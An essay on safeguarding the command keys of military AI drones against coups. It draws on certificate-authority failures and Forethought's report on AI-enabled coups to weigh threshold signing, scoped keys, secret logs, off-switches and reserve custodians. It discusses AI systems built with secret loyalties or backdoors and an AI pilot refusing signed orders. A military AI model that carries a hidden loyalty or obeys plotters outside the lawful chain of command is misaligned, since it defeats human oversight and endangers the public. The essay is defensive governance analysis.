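The most relevant proposals come from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, who may refuse, but a leader with an army of obedient AI systems would not need anyone's cooperation. The report therefore suggests that no individual should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Each officer could command only a small group of machines, so that a general would need human subordinates to direct a large force. Alternatively, several senior officials could be required to approve orders to a large force, possibly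 with a court able to veto them. The report also recommends buying military AI from several independent suppliers, in case one of them has built in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone outside the chain of command. *AI Integrity* (2026) covers defences against secret loyalties and other backdoors.

Neither Forethought nor the memorandum explains how to vet the officials who would approve the orders. There seems to be no well-known published standard for choosing custodians of AI command keys, though a government may have a secret one. Existing security clearances would do part of the vetting, but they mainly test whether someone can keep secrets. The record of CAs could provide some rules, if CA keys are similar enough to AI command keys.

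### How a command key differs from a CA's key

When browser makers dropped TrustCor, its customers could buy certificates elsewhere. If the ministry stopped trusting the custodians of its only command key, the drones would obey nobody until engineers had installed a new one. Let C be the harm from this gap, which the ministry suffers whether or not its suspicion was correct. Let H be the harm it expects if it keeps custodians who turn out to be disloyal, and p the chance that they are. Removing them is the better choice when p × H is greater than C, or

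p > C / H.

For a small CA, C might be 1% of H, so a suspicion of just over 1% would justify removal. For drones that guard a border in wartime, C might be a quarter of H. The ministry would then have reason to keep custodians even if it saw a one-in-five chance that they were disloyal. (These figures are invented.)

Certificate Transparency works because website owners can read the logs and recognise certificates they never requested. Military orders, however, are often secret, so the people they would harm can't look them up. Even someone allowed to read the orders would need to know which were lawful, which is much harder than recognising one's own certificates.

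A false command can also do its damage before anyone reacts. Microsoft responded in the Fina affair within nine hours, which was quick by CA standards but would be far too slow to stop a drone strike. Forethought similarly argues that reviewing an AI system's logs after the event helps a good deal when a plotter needs the system to misbehave many times, but that a single bad response from a military system might be catastrophic.

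The threat of punishment is also weaker for custodians. A CA that issues a false certificate risks losing its business, and it can't use the certificate to take over Mozilla. Custodians who help a coup succeed will answer to a government they helped install. The more likely the coup is to succeed, the less they have to fear, so a chance of discovery that would deter a CA's owner may not deter them.

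Most of the protection therefore has to come before the order takes effect. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that asking a person to approve each strike is already far too late. If they are right, custodians would do more good by approving objectives and limits in advance than by approving each strike. A proposal from West Point's Modern War Institute would still require a person's final approval for actions that could do irreversible harm, and would make the system hand over to a person when its information is less reliable.

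Finally, a CA should be loyal to every user of the web, including foreigners and dissidents, so close ties to a government count against it. A ministry's command key, by contrast, is meant for carrying out the government's lawful orders, so its custodians would normally be officials, and a custodian with no tie to the government would be an odd choice.

A custodian's tie to the government can mean loyalty to the law or to whoever is in charge. White House policy defines the chain of command as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", which leaves open who decides what is lawful. A head of state is often also the formal head of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to demand personal obedience. Custodians who gave it would be the wrong choice, even though they would pass any test of patriotism.

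DarkMatter's work for the UAE government would not by itself disqualify it from holding a UAE command key, but its misleading denials would still be a reason to refuse it. TrustCor's shifting account of its owners would be disqualifying anywhere. CNNIC's carelessness with an intermediate certificate would be worse if the certificate could authorise commands that could start a war. Dishonesty and carelessness are faults in any custodian, but ties to a state have to be judged by which state it is and whom the custodian would obey if the state's leaders broke the law.

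### Who can direct the custodians

Custodians should disclose everyone who can appoint, dismiss, pay or give orders to them. If the custodian is a company, it should also name the people who own or control any holding companies. Whoever vets custodians should ask for documents and compare them with public registers, because TrustCor's auditor did not have to examine the company's shareholders, and WoSign denied a purchase it had already completed.

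However, a list of custodians and their connections would also help anyone who wanted to bribe or threaten them. IANA can name its officers because its ceremonies are public and one officer's card is useless alone. A ministry would probably want to keep the names secret, but it would then lose the help of outsiders like Reardon and Egelman. It could keep some of that benefit by publishing which institutions choose the custodians and showing the names only to cleared inspectors.

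A custodian should also have no stake in misuse. DarkMatter's owner had little to lose by misusing its small certificate business. Requiring no stake at all would exclude everyone suitable, since the government pays all officials' salaries. A more practical rule is that no single person should be able to reward or punish enough custodians to reach the signing threshold. A judge with a permanent post, a career officer and a member of the opposition all have their own interests, but they are unlikely to gain from the same false order.

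It is harder to say whether an AI company should hold a share of the key. Forethought favours contracts that give both the government and the company real bargaining power, especially the power to veto very dangerous projects. The White House memorandum instead requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Subject to the law and to temporary exceptions, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that this was widely seen as a response to the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic.

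Both views have merit. A company is one of the few custodians whom a head of state can't simply dismiss. But nobody elected it, it might refuse to cooperate in the middle of a war, and somebody might buy it. Giving it one share among seven would meet most of these concerns. If an order needed four shares, the company could not block it alone, but it would be one more independent custodian whom plotters could not count on.

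When control of a custodian changes, its authority to sign should lapse until someone has vetted it again. Symantec's purchase of Blue Coat brought an interception company under common ownership with a CA, and Mozilla now requires notice before such deals. For an individual, the equivalent of a sale is a new employer or superior. A newly elected government could use re-vetting to purge every custodian it disliked, but fixed, staggered terms would make this harder. With four signatures needed out of seven, the ministry could suspend up to three custodians at a time without stopping lawful orders, so it would not need the complete halt that Mozilla can impose on a CA.

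### What a signature can do

Each key should work only for a limited purpose. CNNIC gave MCS an intermediate certificate that could be used to issue certificates for any website, whereas ANSSI was limited to French domains after its own incident. A command key could similarly be valid only for certain drones, in a certain area, until a certain date. Forethought suggests, more tentatively, a complete ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. The drones could partly enforce such a ban by rejecting any order with a target area inside the country's borders, whoever had signed it.

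Simultaneous requests can exceed a limit on quantity. Suppose the office may deploy at most fifty drones a day, and two officers each ask for fifty at the same moment. If the software checks both requests before recording either, it will approve a hundred. Blackburn and colleagues solve the same problem in payments by reserving the amount before issuing the permit, so that nothing is left for a second request.

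An emergency may require exceeding such limits, so somebody must be able to change them, and that person holds the most important key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that an update to a chip's rules could change who approves later updates and how many votes they need. A group that reached the threshold once could then keep control permanently. Changing the limits should therefore require more signatures than an ordinary order, and perhaps a waiting period, even though this would sometimes delay an urgent response.

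Stopping the drones should be easier than starting them. Forethought recommends a hard-coded off-switch that is under human control and does not rely on the AI model behaving as intended. It makes sense to require fewer custodians to operate it, since an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than an unwarranted attack. But coup plotters could use the switch too. Forethought points out that many methods of seizing military AI could also keep it from opposing a coup, and an off-switch that two people can operate would work well for this.

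An independent body should log every order, and the drones should reject any order without a receipt from the log, much as Chrome rejects certificates without log timestamps. To keep the orders secret, the log could store only a hash of each order combined with a random number. The random number would stop outsiders from guessing likely orders, hashing them and looking for a match. A cleared inspector could later demand the order behind any entry, and the ministry could not substitute a more innocent one because its hash would differ. *AI Integrity* cites research on tamper-proof logging devices that might be useful here.

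The log would still reveal how many orders the ministry gave and when, unless the ministry added dummy entries. It also could not prove that the custodians had signed nothing else. Producing a signature proves that an order was signed, but according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proving that an order was not signed would probably require evidence from every device that holds the private key. Normal drones would reject an unlogged order, but a drone whose software someone had altered could accept it.

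The most serious weakness is that a log only helps if someone reads it. Outsiders were slow to notice Fina's false certificates even in public logs. Abuse could easily go unnoticed for longer in a secret log with only a handful of cleared readers, particularly if those readers worked for the people who gave the orders. The inspectors should therefore include people the ministry does not appoint, such as legislators from more than one party.

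### Replacing a custodian

The ministry should prepare a second group of custodians before it needs them, because a sole custodian of a command key would be even harder to drop than a large CA like Symantec. If the drones already held the reserve group's public key, the ministry could switch within minutes. This might reduce C in the calculation above from a quarter of H to a hundredth, so the ministry could act on a suspicion of just over 1% instead of 25%. IANA similarly publishes a new root zone key well before using it.

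*Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes the related argument that the government should be able to stop a supplier's system, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one and carry on if its relationship with the supplier fails. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a design with some of the same resilience, in which an agent shared by several users stays available as long as at least one independent chain of permission remains valid.

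A reserve key is also one more key to steal. If each group has a 0.4% chance of misusing its key, the chance that at least one of two groups with working keys does so is about 0.8%. The drones could ignore the reserve key until a separate body, such as a legislative committee, activated it. This would greatly reduce the risk from the reserve group, but the committee could replace the custodians whenever it liked. If it worked with a disloyal reserve group, it could take full control of the drones.

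The government should state in advance the standard of proof the committee must meet to suspend or remove a custodian. DigitalTrust complained that Mozilla had judged it by an unwritten standard. For a command key, two standards would probably work better than one. Mozilla's later test of reasonable suspicion could be enough to suspend a custodian for a month while the others carried on, and permanent removal could require evidence that disloyalty is more likely than not.

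A low standard for suspension invites abuse. A hostile state could plant rumours about one honest custodian after another until the government ran out of them or appointed someone that state controlled. DarkMatter's defenders had a similar worry about relying on press reports. The government can make this tactic less rewarding by choosing replacements at random from people it has already vetted, so that an accuser can't predict who will benefit. A written standard will help some disloyal custodians stay just within it, but without one a government could call any inconvenient custodian a suspect.

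### Power over the custodians

All these rules give power to whoever applies them. A body that vets custodians can pick people who will obey it, and a body that removes them can threaten the rest. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) describes this problem in systems where AI agents judge one another's work. Evaluators may favour particular operators, and promoting those with the best past performance can concentrate power among the established ones. Appeals help only if the people who hear them are independent.

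Browser makers have this power too, but each decides separately, and users can switch browsers. A ministry's drones have no such alternative. The closest substitute is to divide the choice of custodians among several bodies. Suppose four of seven custodians must sign, each has a 5% chance of being disloyal, and one body chooses all seven. If there is a 2% chance that this body is disloyal and picks people who will obey it, the risk of misuse is about 2%. If three bodies instead choose three, two and two custodians, each with the same 2% chance independently of the others, the risk falls to about 0.6%. No single body's custodians could authorise a command or block a lawful one on their own, since either takes four people.

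The figure depends on the bodies being independent. A party that has been in power long enough may have chosen who sits in the legislature, the supreme court and the civil service commission, even though the three are formally separate.

Forethought considers a similar danger when discussing who should interpret an AI system's rules. If military AI systems always deferred to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Courts do not have this power today because soldiers would be unlikely to obey a supreme court that suddenly claimed to run the country, whereas a machine that checks only signatures would obey it.

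One response is to require the custodians' signatures but still let the AI pilot refuse a plainly illegal order that all of them have signed. Forethought wants autonomous military systems to be capable of such refusals, but admits that people may not trust the systems to judge what is illegal and that a clever leader might talk them out of refusing. Allowing refusals would also give some control to whoever trains the pilot. If that is a company, the government will want to know who owns it and whether it has built loyalties of its own into the pilot.
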